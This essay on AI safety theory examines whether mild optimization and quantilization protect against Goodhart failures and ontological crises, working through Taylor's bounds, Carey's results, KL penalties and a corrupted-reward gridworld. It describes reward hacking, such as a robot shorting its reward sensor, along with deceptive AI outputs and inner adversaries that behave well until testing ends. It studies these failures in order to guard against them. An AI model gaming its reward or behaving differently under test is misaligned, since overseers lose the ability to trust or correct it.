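# Whether mild optimization and quantilization protect against ontological crises as well as Goodhart failures

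## What are Goodhart failures, ontological crises and mild optimization?

Mild optimization is a proposal from AI safety research to build artificial agents that pursue their goals with limited strength instead of as hard as they can. Designers seldom manage to write down exactly what they want. A slightly wrong goal may do little damage while an agent pursues it weakly, but a great deal once a powerful agent pursues it with every means available. Researchers call this a Goodhart failure, after the British economist Charles Goodhart. A goal can also go wrong in an ontological crisis, which happens when an agent revises its model of the world and the things its goal was about are not in the new model. It isn't obvious that an agent that optimizes mildly is any safer in an ontological crisis than one that optimizes hard.

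Most of the theory describes an agent's goal with a *utility function*. In *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents*, Pärnpuu (2016) defines it as a function that assigns a number to each outcome, with higher numbers for preferred outcomes, and says the agent tries to bring about the outcomes with the highest numbers. Designers usually can't compute what they care about, so they give the agent a *proxy*, a measurable goal that stands in for the intended one. For example, a school that rewards teachers for test scores is using those scores as a proxy for learning.

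A utility function applies to the agent's model of the world. An agent's *ontology* is the set of states and objects it uses to model the world. This follows the computer science sense of the word, which, as Pärnpuu notes, means the way a particular system represents reality. In philosophy, "ontology" is the study of what reality is like. The *referent* of a term in the agent's goal is the thing in the world that the term picks out. For example, the referent of "room temperature" in a thermostat's program is the actual warmth of the room. A proxy can have a real referent and still be a bad goal. Test scores exist, and a program can add them up correctly, but they are not the same thing as learning.

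### How selection breaks a proxy

Goodhart remarked in 1975 that an observed statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone tries to use it for control. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) made this more precise in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*. Each state *s* in a set *S* of possible states of the world has a true value *G*(*s*) and a proxy value *M*(*s*). The decision-maker can't act on *G* directly, so it allows only states where *M*(*s*) is at least some threshold *c*. Raising *c* makes the selection stronger. A Goodhart effect occurs when this optimization makes the statistical relationship between *G* and *M* collapse, and Manheim and Garrabrant describe four ways this can happen.

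*Regressional* Goodhart comes from noise. If the proxy equals the goal plus a random error, the options with the highest proxy scores tend to have large errors as well as large true values. A coach who drafts basketball players by height alone gets better players than one who drafts at random, but not as good as their heights suggested. Suppose the true values and the errors both follow normal curves centred on zero, with the same spread. An option that scores 4 on the proxy then has an expected true value of 2, and one that scores 6 has an expected true value of 3. Selecting harder still raises the expected true value, but by less than the proxy scores suggest. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this effect as unavoidable for any inexact measure.

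In *causal* Goodhart, the proxy is correlated with the goal but doesn't cause it, so a decision-maker who changes the proxy leaves the goal unchanged. For example, umbrellas are correlated with rain, but carrying one won't make it rain.

*Extremal* Goodhart is a failure of extrapolation. Very high proxy values occur in unusual states, where the ordinary relationship between the proxy and the goal may not hold. In Manheim and Garrabrant's example, an instrument reads too low once the wind exceeds its design tolerance, so the usual link between measured wind speed and storm damage breaks in the storms that matter most.

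*Adversarial* Goodhart requires a second agent with its own goals. In the standard story, which may not be true, the British authorities in colonial India paid a bounty for dead cobras, and people responded by breeding cobras.

Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, a survey of the problems facing agents that are part of the world they act on, claim that these failures tend to appear in order as optimization power increases, first regressional, then causal, then extremal, then adversarial. Part of their reasoning is that weak optimization may never leave the ordinary states, so it gives no sign that the proxy fails in the extreme ones. Adversaries that arise inside the system's own search won't show up until that search is powerful enough to produce them, and even then they have a motive to behave until testing is over. Demski and Garrabrant describe the ordering as rough and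 give no measurements to support it. It fits the causal case least well, since the person with the umbrella isn't optimizing hard at all. It does support their warning that overcoming the early failures is little evidence that the later ones will be overcome.

*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, a reply to the blog post in which Garrabrant first set out the four kinds of Goodhart failure, objects that "adversarial" is too broad to be much use as a category and that "regressional" doesn't seem to be what the original law was about. The second objection has some force here, because if regressional Goodhart were the only kind, the highest-scoring option would still be the best bet and nobody would need mild optimization.

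Whether hard selection merely disappoints or does harm depends largely on how common very large errors are. According to the summary in *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), narrowing selection to a smaller and smaller top fraction of options stays worthwhile when very large true values are more common than very large errors. As large errors become relatively more common, selection first becomes useless and then harmful, with the expected true value falling as selection gets harder. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) summarizes the shared finding of this literature, which is that the gap between proxy and goal widens with optimization pressure and is a property of the proxy rather than of the optimizer's intentions.

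*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) concludes that a sufficiently capable agent that simply maximizes a proxy will cause a catastrophe unless the proxy carries an astronomical number of bits of information about the true reward. The paper also proves a more hopeful result, called Goldilocks' Law. However few bits the designers convey, there is some proxy with which an agent of sufficiently constrained capabilities does better than the performance already available today. The theorem guarantees only that a suitable proxy exists, not that the designers' proxy is suitable. The paper makes a very clear case for limiting optimization, but it assumes that the proxy keeps its meaning throughout.

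### How a goal loses its referent

The term "ontological crisis" comes from de Blanc's *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011). De Blanc considers an agent whose programmers understood its original ontology and specified a utility function over the states in it. The agent then replaces that ontology with one it believes is more accurate. The crisis is that the agent's goal may no longer be well defined, because the utility function takes the old states as input and the agent no longer represents the world in terms of them.

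De Blanc gives the example of an agent that models the world with classical physics and has the goal of keeping a region of space at a particular temperature. In its ontology, temperature depends on how atoms move, so its utility function does too. The agent then adopts quantum physics, in which atoms are neither clearly defined nor fundamental. Its new ontology might not refer to atoms at all. The agent may now be able to predict the gas's behaviour better than before, but have no way to work out how much utility to assign to a given state.

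One way to avoid an ontological crisis is to define the goal purely in terms of the agent's inputs, such as a reward signal, because the set of possible inputs stays the same however the agent's theories change. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because designers care about effects in the world, a reward signal is only a proxy for those effects, and the agent may learn to manipulate the signal. This approach therefore exposes the agent to Goodhart failures. De Blanc instead proposes *goal translation*, which maps states of the new ontology to states of the old one so that the agent can keep applying its old utility function.

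Demski and Garrabrant point out that human values survive even radical changes in physics because people value things like tables, chairs and other people, which belong to high-level models of the world. People who learn about quantum mechanics still want a warm house. *Ontological crisis in humans*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, similarly observes that people in practice seem to keep their old ontology and preferences, and just add some rules for when to consult the new physics. An agent built this way might avoid many ontological crises. But Demski and Garrabrant leave open what happens to values when the high-level model itself shifts. Problems can also arise without new physics. *Ontology identification problem*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment that Eliezer Yudkowsky started, predicts that an advanced agent will find a more efficient way to represent the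 objects in its goal long before it discovers anything about particles.

The temperature example shows what an ontological crisis is, but it's weak evidence about what one would look like in a learned system whose concepts nobody wrote down. *How toy models of ontology changes can be misleading* argues that simple toy models of ontology change are very unhelpful.

### Why the two failures respond differently to pressure

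In Manheim and Garrabrant's set-up, the set of states *S* stays fixed and every state in it has a proxy value. Selection or intervention breaks the relationship between the proxy and the goal. If the threshold *c* is low enough that every state is acceptable, and nobody intervenes on the causes, the relationship returns to what it was when first measured.

An ontological crisis replaces *S* with a new set of states. *M*(*s*) has no value yet for these states, so there is no number to compare with the threshold, and lowering *c* doesn't help. De Blanc says that the agent has to resolve the crisis before it can make plans towards its goals. Unlike a Goodhart failure, which gets worse with selection pressure, a goal can lose its referent without any selection. The temperature agent has this problem even if it only compares two states.

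However, an ontological crisis can lead to a Goodhart failure. If the agent reinterprets its goal slightly wrongly, the new goal is a proxy, and everything said earlier about selecting on proxies applies to it. Limiting how hard the agent optimizes can't stop the goal from losing its referent, but it might limit what the agent does next. How much that helps presumably depends on what the goal has become.

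### What can become of the goal

One possibility is that the goal gives every option the same value. Arbital describes a diamond-seeking agent whose utility function recognizes carbon atoms only if they are fundamental objects. A universe made of quarks contains no such atoms, so the function returns the same number for every quark universe, however many diamonds humans would count in it. The same would happen to the temperature agent if its program looked for moving atoms, found none in any state, and scored all states alike.

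Another is that the goal ranks the options arbitrarily, so the agent still prefers some actions to others, but its preferences have no sensible connection with what the designers wanted. This can grow out of the flat case if the options don't have exactly the same value, because even a small difference can determine what the agent does. If the diamond agent keeps even a tiny probability on the old physics being true, its actions affect its utility only in those improbable worlds, so it will choose its actions for their effects there. In Arbital's version, the agent tries to make diamonds in a hypothetical outer universe, where a giant computer built of classical atoms is simulating the quantum physics that the agent observes. It is hard to predict what that would lead the agent to do in the real world.

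The last outcome is that the goal attaches to a nearby wrong thing. The temperature agent might attach "temperature" to the reading on a thermometer, which matches the warmth of the room until someone puts the thermometer in a cup of tea. Some nearby things aren't clearly wrong. Arbital discusses whether an agent that valued carbon before it knew about neutrons should count carbon-14, which forms the same chemical bonds as ordinary carbon but has two extra neutrons. It compares this with the question of whether a chimpanzee counts as a person. More facts about neutrons or chimpanzee brains don't settle such questions, because the answer depends on what the designers would want. A nearby wrong thing is probably the hardest of these outcomes to notice, since it agrees with the right thing most of the time.

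Sometimes a concept in the old model has no counterpart in the new one. Pärnpuu imagines a medieval engineer who builds a machine to eradicate disease and gives it a model in which witches are the cause. When the machine learns that witches don't cause disease, the concept "witch" has no natural successor, and it is hard to see what would justify replacing witches with bacteria. Pärnpuu treats this as a fault in the original design rather than an ontological crisis in the strict sense, but the goal still no longer refers to anything. Pärnpuu also warns that when the evaluation of a goal goes wrong, it won't necessarily produce an error and may keep producing skewed results, so designers can't count on the machine to stop and report a problem.

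### A new model or a new world

In de Blanc's example, the heater warms the room by the same amount before and after the agent adopts quantum physics, and only the agent's description of the gas changes. *Ontology identification*, a tutorial on the problem, also defines it by a change in description, as the problem of giving a goal to an advanced agent whose representation of the world is likely to change in ways nobody foresaw during development.

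The world can also change while the agent's representation stays the same. Manheim and Garrabrant illustrate causal Goodhart with a row of new windmills, which can slow the wind enough to invalidate the model used to place them. Pärnpuu similarly distinguishes changes in how finely a model describes the same environment from changes in the context around the goal. His example of the latter is a medical system that defines human beings as purely biological organisms and then encounters patients with artificial limbs and computer chips in their brains. The system may represent these patients quite accurately, but its definition no longer matches what people mean by a human being.

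When someone claims that a safety method "handles change", it matters whether the change is in the agent's representation or in the world. A physically harmless action stays harmless if only the representation changes, even if the agent now judges it differently, but it may become harmful if the world changes. Much of the related experimental work studies *goal misgeneralization*, in which a system competently pursues, under new conditions, a goal that matched the intended one only in training. In these experiments, often the surroundings differ and there is no sign that the system has revised its ontology, so the results bear only indirectly on whether a method protects against ontological crises.

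### Painting one car pink

Arbital's *Mild optimization* introduces the idea with the example of asking a powerful AI to paint one car pink. A mildly optimizing AI paints the car and stops. It doesn't cover the galaxy in pink cars or keep trying to improve the twentieth decimal place of its car-painting score.

Capping the goal at one car isn't enough to get this behaviour. An agent that maximizes the *probability* that at least one car is pink will prefer 0.9999 to 0.999, and it can always do something more to raise the probability. Telling the agent to keep its side effects small is also different from making it mild, because it could minimize side effects as ruthlessly as it maximizes anything else, which would put any flaw in the measure of side effects under full optimization pressure. Mildness limits the pressure itself. The hope expressed on Arbital is that a stable form of mildness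 would reduce the pressure on other parts of the system that are flawed. A goal that has shifted to something close to the intended one, but wrong, seems to be one of those parts. A goal that refers to nothing at all is harder to fit into this picture, because it is already broken before the agent starts optimizing.

The best-studied way to make an agent mild is the quantilizer, which Jessica Taylor proposed at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the theory of AI alignment. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), a quantilizer starts from a base distribution of trusted actions, such as actions weighted by how likely a person would be to take them, and ranks them by expected utility. It then picks one at random from the top fraction, say the best 1%, instead of taking the single best action. Taylor proved a bound on the quantilizer's expected cost relative to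 that of acting directly from the base distribution.

When the terms of an agent's goal no longer refer to what they did, mild optimization might protect by limiting the harm the agent does, by keeping the agent useful, or both. An agent can meet one of these standards and fail the other. Demski and Garrabrant are concerned with harm when they say that if somebody makes a system less powerful, "it may stop being useful; but it should fail safely". A temperature agent that lost its goal and switched itself off would meet that demand if nothing in the cold room needed the heat. In a ward for premature babies, switching off would itself be harmful, so the distinction between harm and lost usefulness depends on what people rely on the agent for. Where the distinction holds, the natural baseline for both is what the trusted behaviour would have achieved without the agent's goal. Harm is limited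 if the agent never does much worse than that baseline in expectation. Usefulness is kept if the agent still does better than the baseline, judged by what its designers wanted rather than by whatever its utility function now counts.

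## What does quantilization guarantee against Goodhart failures?

Taylor's bound on a quantilizer's expected harm, from *Quantilizers* (2015), holds even if the designers don't know what their utility function leaves out. But the bound is only useful if the trusted behaviour does little harm, and much of the disagreement about quantilizers is over whether designers could know that.

### How a quantilizer chooses

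A quantilizer ranks actions by their expected utility under a utility function *U* and samples from the top fraction *q* of a base distribution *γ*. This fraction consists of the highest-ranked actions whose probabilities under *γ* add up to *q*. The quantilizer chooses each of these actions with its base probability divided by *q*, so that the probabilities add up to 1.

The last action on this part of the list may only partly fit. Suppose the base probabilities, from the best action to the worst, are 0.06, 0.08 and 0.86, and *q* is 0.1. The best action uses 0.06 of the 0.1, so the quantilizer takes it with probability 0.06/0.1 = 0.6. Only 0.04 is left for the second action, so its probability is 0.4 instead of 0.8. The third action has probability 0.

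*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) describes imitation and optimization as the two extremes of quantilization. When *q* = 1, the agent imitates the base distribution *γ*. As *q* approaches 0, the agent approaches a maximizer that only takes actions with nonzero probability under *γ*.

Taylor and Carey both put actions with equal utility in an arbitrary order. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) avoids this by sharing the remaining probability among the tied actions in proportion to their base probabilities. Taylor's bound holds either way, but the behaviour can differ considerably. If every action has the same utility, the proportional rule reproduces the base distribution exactly, while an arbitrary order with *q* = 0.1 could select any tenth of it.

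The fraction *q* is a share of probability, so the number of actions doesn't matter. A clever agent couldn't make a dangerous plan more likely by filling the top of the list with thousands of trivial variations on it, because the variations would have to share whatever probability *γ* gives to that plan.

MIRI illustrates the intended effect with a system whose goal is to cure cancer. A maximizer with a careless utility function might reduce cancer rates by increasing the rate of some other terminal illness. A quantilizer is much less likely to do this if its base distribution assigns the strategy low probability.

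### The bound and why it holds

Write *Q*(*a*) for the probability that the quantilizer takes action *a*. This is *γ*(*a*)/*q* for actions near the top of the list, something smaller for an action that only partly fits, and zero for the rest. So for every action,

*Q*(*a*) ≤ *γ*(*a*)/*q*.

In other words, the *density ratio*, *Q*(*a*)/*γ*(*a*), never exceeds 1/*q*.

Now let *C*(*a*) be the *hidden cost* of action *a*, meaning the harm it does that the utility function doesn't count. For example, *C*(*a*) could be how much worse the outcome is, by the designers' real values, than if the agent had done nothing, with a cost of zero for actions that make nothing worse. Since *C*(*a*) is never negative, multiplying both sides of the inequality by it preserves the inequality. Adding up over all actions gives

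Σ *Q*(*a*)*C*(*a*) ≤ (1/*q*) Σ *γ*(*a*)*C*(*a*).

A *q*-quantilizer's expected hidden cost is at most the base distribution's expected hidden cost divided by *q*. A 0.1-quantilizer therefore has at most 10 times the base distribution's expected hidden cost, and a 0.01-quantilizer has at most 100 times.

This second step doesn't use the utility function, so the bound holds even if *U* ranks the most harmful actions first. This makes the bound useful against Goodhart failures, where the designers don't know in advance which actions the proxy overrates.

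No other kind of agent can get more done by taking some action more than 1/*q* times as often as the base distribution does and still offer the same protection against every possible hidden cost. Suppose a policy takes an action *a*\* that often, and that *a*\* has a hidden cost of 1/*γ*(*a*\*) while every other action costs nothing. The base distribution *γ* then has an expected cost of 1, but the policy has an expected cost above 1/*q*, which breaks the guarantee.

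No policy that obeys this limit gets more expected utility than the quantilizer. The limit allows each action *a* a probability of at most *γ*(*a*)/*q*. The quantilizer gives the best action its maximum, then the next best, and so on until no probability is left. Any other policy within the limit has to move some of that probability to lower-ranked actions, which can't raise expected utility.

A simpler agent could draw ten actions from the base distribution and take the best. An action must turn up among the ten draws to be chosen, so its probability of being chosen is at most ten times its base probability. This gives the same cost bound as a 0.1-quantilizer. But if the utilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best of ten draws averages about 0.91, and the 0.1-quantilizer averages 0.95.

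### A thousand actions

In a simple example, an agent has 1,000 possible actions, all equally likely under the base distribution. One causes 1,000 units of hidden harm and the others cause none, so the base distribution's expected harm is 1. A 0.1-quantilizer picks at random from the 100 actions with the highest utility. If the harmful action is among them, the expected harm is 10, which is the guaranteed limit of ten times the base distribution's expected harm. If it isn't, the expected harm is zero. A maximizer that ranks the harmful action first always takes it and causes 1,000 units of harm.

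These figures are averages. When the bad action is in the top 100, the quantilizer causes no loss 99 times out of 100 and a loss of 1,000 the other time. If the bad action is a disaster, the quantilizer raises the chance of disaster from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100. That increase might be acceptable for a stock-trading loss and unacceptable for a pandemic.

Demski and Garrabrant make a similar point with a heap of apples. If only one apple in a large heap is rotten, picking at random is very likely safe, while optimizing as hard as possible might mean choosing only among bad apples. They find it appealing that designers can trust a class of actions without trusting any particular action in it.

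The quantilizer's advantage depends on the harm being concentrated in a few actions. Suppose instead that 100 of the 1,000 actions each cause a hidden harm of 10. The expected harm under the base distribution is still 1. If those 100 actions also have the highest utility, the 0.1-quantilizer causes a harm of 10 every time, and so does the maximizer.

We can calculate how much utility the protection loses by returning to the example with a single bad action. We give the actions utilities from 1 to 1,000, on the same scale as the hidden cost, and assume the worst case, in which the bad action has the highest utility.

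| *q* | Actions the agent chooses among | Average utility | Expected hidden cost | Utility minus hidden cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (imitation) | 1,000 | 500.5 | 1 | 499.5 |
| 0.1 | 100 | 950.5 | 10 | 940.5 |
| 0.045 | 45 | 978 | 22.2 | 955.8 |
| 0.01 | 10 | 995.5 | 100 | 895.5 |
| 0.001 (maximizing) | 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |

The best result comes at about *q* = 0.045. At a larger *q* the agent takes too many mediocre actions, and at a smaller *q* it takes the bad action too often. The gain over imitation is large here because the utilities differ a lot. If they were nearly equal, moving away from the base distribution would add risk for almost no gain.

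### An adversary who places the error

In the table, the hidden cost falls where it does the most damage. In 2016, Taylor used the same worst-case assumption to give the theorem a second interpretation. Let *g* be the proxy and *f* the true objective. The designers know only that the average error |*g*(*a*) − *f*(*a*)| over the base distribution is at most *k*. An adversary sees the agent's policy and then chooses any *f* that satisfies this condition. The goal is to find the policy that guarantees the highest true value.

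The adversary never makes an action's true value higher than its proxy score, since that would use up some of the permitted error to help the agent. So every error is an overestimate, and *g* − *f* behaves like a hidden cost whose average under the base distribution is at most *k*. The adversary does the most damage by putting all the error on an action with the highest density ratio. If that ratio is *t*, the agent's guaranteed value is its expected proxy score minus *tk*. For any given *t*, the quantilizer with *q* = 1/*t* has the highest expected proxy score. The best reply to the adversary is therefore a quantilizer for some *q*, unless doing nothing has a higher guaranteed value.

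This reading requires a stronger assumption and gives a stronger guarantee. If the designers assume only that ordinary actions do little harm, the theorem limits harm but doesn't guarantee usefulness. If they also assume that the proxy is roughly right about ordinary actions, they get a minimum for the true value of what the agent does. A school could get some evidence for the second assumption by checking whether test scores roughly match learning across the teaching methods already in use. The check wouldn't cover untried methods, but a quantilizer based on ordinary teaching would rarely choose one.

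The adversary is also why a quantilizer chooses at random. An agent that always takes the same action *a* gives that action a density ratio of 1/*γ*(*a*), which is enormous if the action is rare under *γ*. Carey points out that most published methods for combining imitation with optimization use a weighted sum of the two. If actions vary continuously and an agent always takes the one with the highest sum, that exact action has zero probability under the demonstrations, so the hidden loss has no limit. A KL penalty doesn't cap the density ratio either, because it penalizes the average of the ratio's logarithm.

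In 2023, Alex Altair asked why a quantilizer shouldn't also cut off the very top of the distribution, where the proxy is least believable. LessWrong's overview page *Quantilization* lists the question. Cutting off the top doesn't help against the adversary. Sampling between the 85th and 95th percentiles allows the same density ratio of 10 as sampling from the top tenth, so the adversary can do as much damage, and the agent gets a lower proxy score. Cutting off the top does help if the designers know that errors grow towards the top. If they knew the whole distribution of errors and true values, they wouldn't need to randomize. They could calculate which percentile has the highest expected true value and always take the action there, although small mistakes about the distribution can change the answer a lot.

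### Choosing the fraction

Designers are unlikely to know *k*, so they would have to choose *q* by judgement. In the hopeful case, most actions have modest proxy scores and low hidden costs, a smaller group has high scores and low costs, and a very few have the highest scores but enormous costs. Quantilizing works well when the top fraction consists mostly of actions from that smaller group.

If *q* is too large, the agent mostly takes mediocre actions and is hardly better than an imitator. Shrinking *q* too far leaves only the harmful top scorers. Suppose the ten highest-scoring actions in the thousand-action example are all ways of cheating. A 0.1-quantilizer then cheats one time in ten and a 0.01-quantilizer cheats every time, though both satisfy Taylor's bound. In the harmful regime that *Take Goodhart Seriously* describes, a designer who shrinks *q* to make the agent more capable makes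 it worse.

Sometimes no quantilization fraction works, because the only way to score well on the proxy is to do harm. An agent that pursues such a proxy does badly whether it maximizes or quantilizes, so it needs a better proxy.

One alternative is to choose among all actions whose scores are within, say, 10% of the highest possible score. This avoids the mediocre actions but makes it more likely that only harmful ones remain. It also gives up Taylor's bound. If a single action in 1,000 scores within 10% of the highest possible score, the agent takes that action every time, with a density ratio of 1,000.

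Another option is to change the task so that at least one safe plan is sure to score well. For example, designers could give an agent the goal of making one paperclip, cap its utility at one, and leave wire and simple tools within reach. A safe plan probably has many slight variations that are also safe, and together they could make up much of the top fraction. This depends on a safe plan existing, which designers can be fairly confident about for a paperclip but not for a problem that nobody knows how to solve.

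### When hidden effects can be good

So far the utility function has left out only harms. It could also leave out benefits, and this matters a great deal. Carey treats an action's true performance as the sum of an explicit reward *U*, which the agent knows, and an implicit reward *I*, which it doesn't. The base distribution comes from human demonstrations, whose average implicit reward must be at least −*k*. The reasoning is that a good teacher who leaves something out of the instructions has to show it in the demonstrations.

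If no action has a hidden benefit greater than some number *c*, a quantilizer has the best guarantee. Its expected performance is at least its expected explicit reward minus *k*/*q* minus *c*(1 − *q*)/*q*. With *c* = 0, this is Taylor's result. The last term accounts for hidden benefits that offset hidden harms in the base distribution's average. Suppose 999 of the 1,000 actions have a hidden benefit of 10 and the other has a hidden cost of 10,990. The base distribution still loses only 1 on average, so the demonstrations look as safe as before. But a 0.1-quantilizer with the bad action in its top 100 loses 100 on average, compared with 10 in the original example.

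If hidden losses can't exceed *c* but hidden benefits have no limit, either maximizing or imitating gives the best guarantee. Maximizing guarantees the highest explicit reward minus *c*, and imitating guarantees the average explicit reward minus *k*. A quantilizer between the two has a worse guarantee than the better of them. An agent that can only control the watering in a greenhouse may as well maximize if the worst possible result is a dead tomato crop and the designers can accept that loss. If the worst result is much more serious, imitating may be better.

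Carey proves that when hidden value can be unlimited in both directions, only exact imitation has any guarantee. A policy that differs from the demonstrations must take some action more often than the demonstrators do and another less often. In the thousand-action example, suppose one of the top 100 actions has a hidden value of −1 million and one action outside the top 100 has a hidden value of +1 million. These cancel out in the demonstrations. The 0.1-quantilizer takes the harmful action one time in 100 and never takes the beneficial one, so it loses 10,000 on average. Larger hidden values can make this loss arbitrarily large, and the same construction works for every *q* below 1.

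This is consistent with Taylor's bound. The demonstrations in this example have an expected harm of 1,000, and the quantilizer has ten times as much, as the bound allows. The mistake was to conclude from a net loss of zero that the demonstrations were nearly harmless. Taylor's adversary can't hide harm this way, because Taylor's condition limits the average size of the errors, so errors in opposite directions don't cancel.

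It's unclear how often real tasks are like this. MIRI's announcement of Taylor's paper acknowledges that quantilizers behave poorly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility. Small everyday choices might have very large long-run effects, some good and some bad, that roughly cancel out for people who can't predict them. A quantilizer could cause most of the harm without the benefit that would have offset it.

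But Carey's result is about the worst case. To lose much in practice, the quantilizer has to favour actions with hidden harms or avoid actions with hidden benefits. If its ranking is unrelated to these effects, they should still cancel on average. I expect them to be related mainly where doing good lowers the proxy score. For example, a delivery driver who stops to help at an accident does something valuable but arrives late, so a quantilizer that ranks people's driving by delivery time will tend to leave out this kind of behaviour.

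Carey's theorems also describe an ideal quantilizer. A real one has a limited sample of demonstrations and can only approximate their top fraction, which is partly why Carey also tested quantilizers in experiments.

### Do power and danger rise together?

Demski and Garrabrant ask where trusted distributions would come from. In *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, Jermyn (2022) considers training a model on human writing and prompting it to describe how a good person would accomplish the task. The designers could then take many samples and keep one of the best. Even the prompt is a risk, since the model might produce the plan of someone who mistakenly thinks they are good.

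Prompting a language model also weakens the guarantee. In *RyanCarey's Shortform* (2021), Carey argues that language models such as GPT-3 can count as quantilizers, but with a very low *q*, equal to the probability that a human would write the prompt. If that probability is one in a million, a continuation can be up to a million times as likely after the prompt as it was in human writing generally. The guarantee then only limits expected harm to a million times the level in human writing, which is little use.

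Jermyn's main objection is that a quantilizer becomes more powerful only by becoming more dangerous. A model that samples once is about as capable as a random good person. It's very unlikely to take over the world or to solve problems in quantum chemistry, because both outcomes are improbable under the base distribution. Taking many samples and keeping the best makes both more likely. The model might then write as a biologist more capable than any who exists, or as a deceptive AI pretending to be a capable and good biologist.

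Jermyn also objects to the amount of computation quantilization needs. Selecting the top fraction *q* takes about 1/*q* samples and provides log₂(1/*q*) bits of selection, so 10 bits take about 1,000 samples and 20 bits take about a million. Jermyn thinks a developer would probably do better by training a bigger model for longer. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, predicts that quantilizers and similar agents would lose too much performance for the safety they provide, because they restrict planning and execution everywhere. LessWrong's overview describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design.

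Taylor proposed a way around the trade-off, *targeted impact*. The designers require the quantilizer to have a low impact only in a restricted domain they specify, hoping to get more of the benefit of maximizing without a proportional increase in cost. Jermyn couldn't see how this was an improvement, because the resulting algorithm looked the same as the ordinary one, and asked readers to explain. None of the replies under the post does.

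One reply says that Jermyn makes the wrong comparison, because quantilizers are supposed to be safer than other kinds of agent, not to make generative models safer, and only in cases where the training distribution is safe and the task doesn't require much filtering. This seems right to me, but it limits Jermyn's objection rather than refuting it. Taylor's bound allows danger to rise with power and only limits how fast. In the table above, going from imitation to *q* = 0.1 nearly doubles the utility and adds at most 9 to the expected hidden cost, which is a good trade if the base cost really is 1. For a task that people almost never accomplish, *q* would have to be tiny, and Jermyn's pessimism seems justified.

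The proof needs the *average* hidden cost under the base distribution to be finite, but individual actions can have arbitrarily high hidden costs if they are rare enough. Another commenter is therefore not quite correct in saying that the guarantee disappears if the hidden cost of an action has no upper limit. Jermyn agrees with the commenter and doubts that useful limits exist. That doubt still matters in practice because rare actions are hard to check. If one action in a million has a hidden cost of a million, it contributes 1 to the average, and a designer who inspects a thousand samples will almost certainly never see it.

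A third suggestion is to train the model on its better outputs, so that its representation of a fairly good biologist gradually improves. Jermyn doesn't find this very comforting, since there could be a continuous path from an average human to a very dangerous model. The limits on the density ratio also multiply with each round. If each round keeps the top tenth of the previous round's outputs, after three rounds an output can be up to 1,000 times as likely as it was at the start.

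The commenter who defends quantilizers thinks the safety of the training distribution matters more than the trade-off between filtering and safety. If the safety problem were solved, training a second model on the filtered outputs might even remove the need for repeated sampling. But filtering can turn a small flaw in the base distribution into a serious one. If the original model writes as a deceptive AI once in 10,000 samples, and those samples have the highest scores, a 0.001-quantilizer will choose one of them one time in ten.

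## How well does staying close to trusted behaviour prevent reward hacking in practice?

Developers of language models usually keep them close to trusted behaviour with a KL penalty instead of a quantilizer. The penalty lowers a model's reward as its behaviour moves away from how it behaved before reward training. It is meant to prevent *reward hacking*, the form that Goodhart failures take in reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to get a high reward, and it may find ways of getting it that its designers didn't want.

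### How a KL penalty differs from a quantilizer

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses from a base model, and developers use the comparisons to train a reward model that scores responses. They then train the language model to score highly. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, write the objective as finding the policy *π* that maximizes

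E[*U*(*π*)] − *β* *D*(*π* ‖ *π*₀),

where *U* is the reward, *π*₀ is the base model and *β* is the weight of the penalty. *D* is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is the average logarithm of the density ratio over the responses that the trained model gives. The solution multiplies each response's base probability by the exponential of its reward over the penalty weight:

*π*(*x*) = *π*₀(*x*) exp(*U*(*x*)/*β*) / *Z*,

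where *Z* is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1.

The density ratio is therefore exp(*U*(*x*)/*β*)/*Z*, which grows exponentially with the reward and is bounded above only if the reward is. If all rewards lie between 0 and *B*, the ratio is at most exp(*B*/*β*). A quantilizer's density ratio is at most 1/*q*, whatever the rewards are.

Suppose a base model produces a hack once in a million responses, every other response has a reward of 0, and *β* is 1. The trained model produces the hack about 2% of the time if the hack's reward is 10, and 99.8% of the time if it is 20. A quantilizer uses only how responses rank by reward, so a 0.01-quantilizer produces the hack at most once in 10,000 responses in both cases.

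The density ratio can also be very large when the KL divergence is small. A model that produces this hack 1% of the time and otherwise behaves like the base model has a divergence of only about 0.08, although it hacks 10,000 times as often as the base model. A 0.1-quantilizer has a much larger divergence, about 2.3, because everything it does is ten times as likely as under the base model, but it never increases the probability of any action by more than that factor.

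### Quantilizers in a gridworld and three games

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) studies agents whose reward signal is wrong in some states. In one example, a house robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and gives it the maximum reward. The paper proves that no agent can handle such errors without some assumption about them, because if any pattern of errors is possible, every agent's worst-case loss is at least half that of the worst agent. Without such an assumption, the robot can't tell whether the false reward is for standing in the shower or for baking cakes.

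Everitt and colleagues assume that few states have false rewards and many have high true rewards. Their quantilizer visits every state, picks one at random from those whose observed reward reaches a threshold, and stays there. If at most 0.1% of states have false rewards, the quantilizer loses at most about 6% of the maximum reward in the long run. Under the same assumptions, an agent that maximizes observed reward can lose nearly all of the maximum reward. The quantilizer's base distribution is uniform over states, which is safe only because false rewards are rare.

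They tested this on a grid of 25 tiles. One tile gave an observed reward of 1 but had a true reward of 0. There were one, two or four goal tiles with a true reward of 0.9, and the empty tiles had a reward of 0.1. Each agent had 100 runs of a million steps. Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning method, spent almost all its time on the false tile. The average true rewards were:

| Goal tiles | Q-learning | Quantilizer, threshold 0.2 | Quantilizer, threshold 0.5 | Quantilizer, threshold 0.8 |
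|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.009 | 0.378 | 0.133 | 0.049 |
| 2 | 0.031 | 0.594 | 0.621 | 0.504 |
| 4 | 0.009 | 0.738 | 0.666 | 0.765 |

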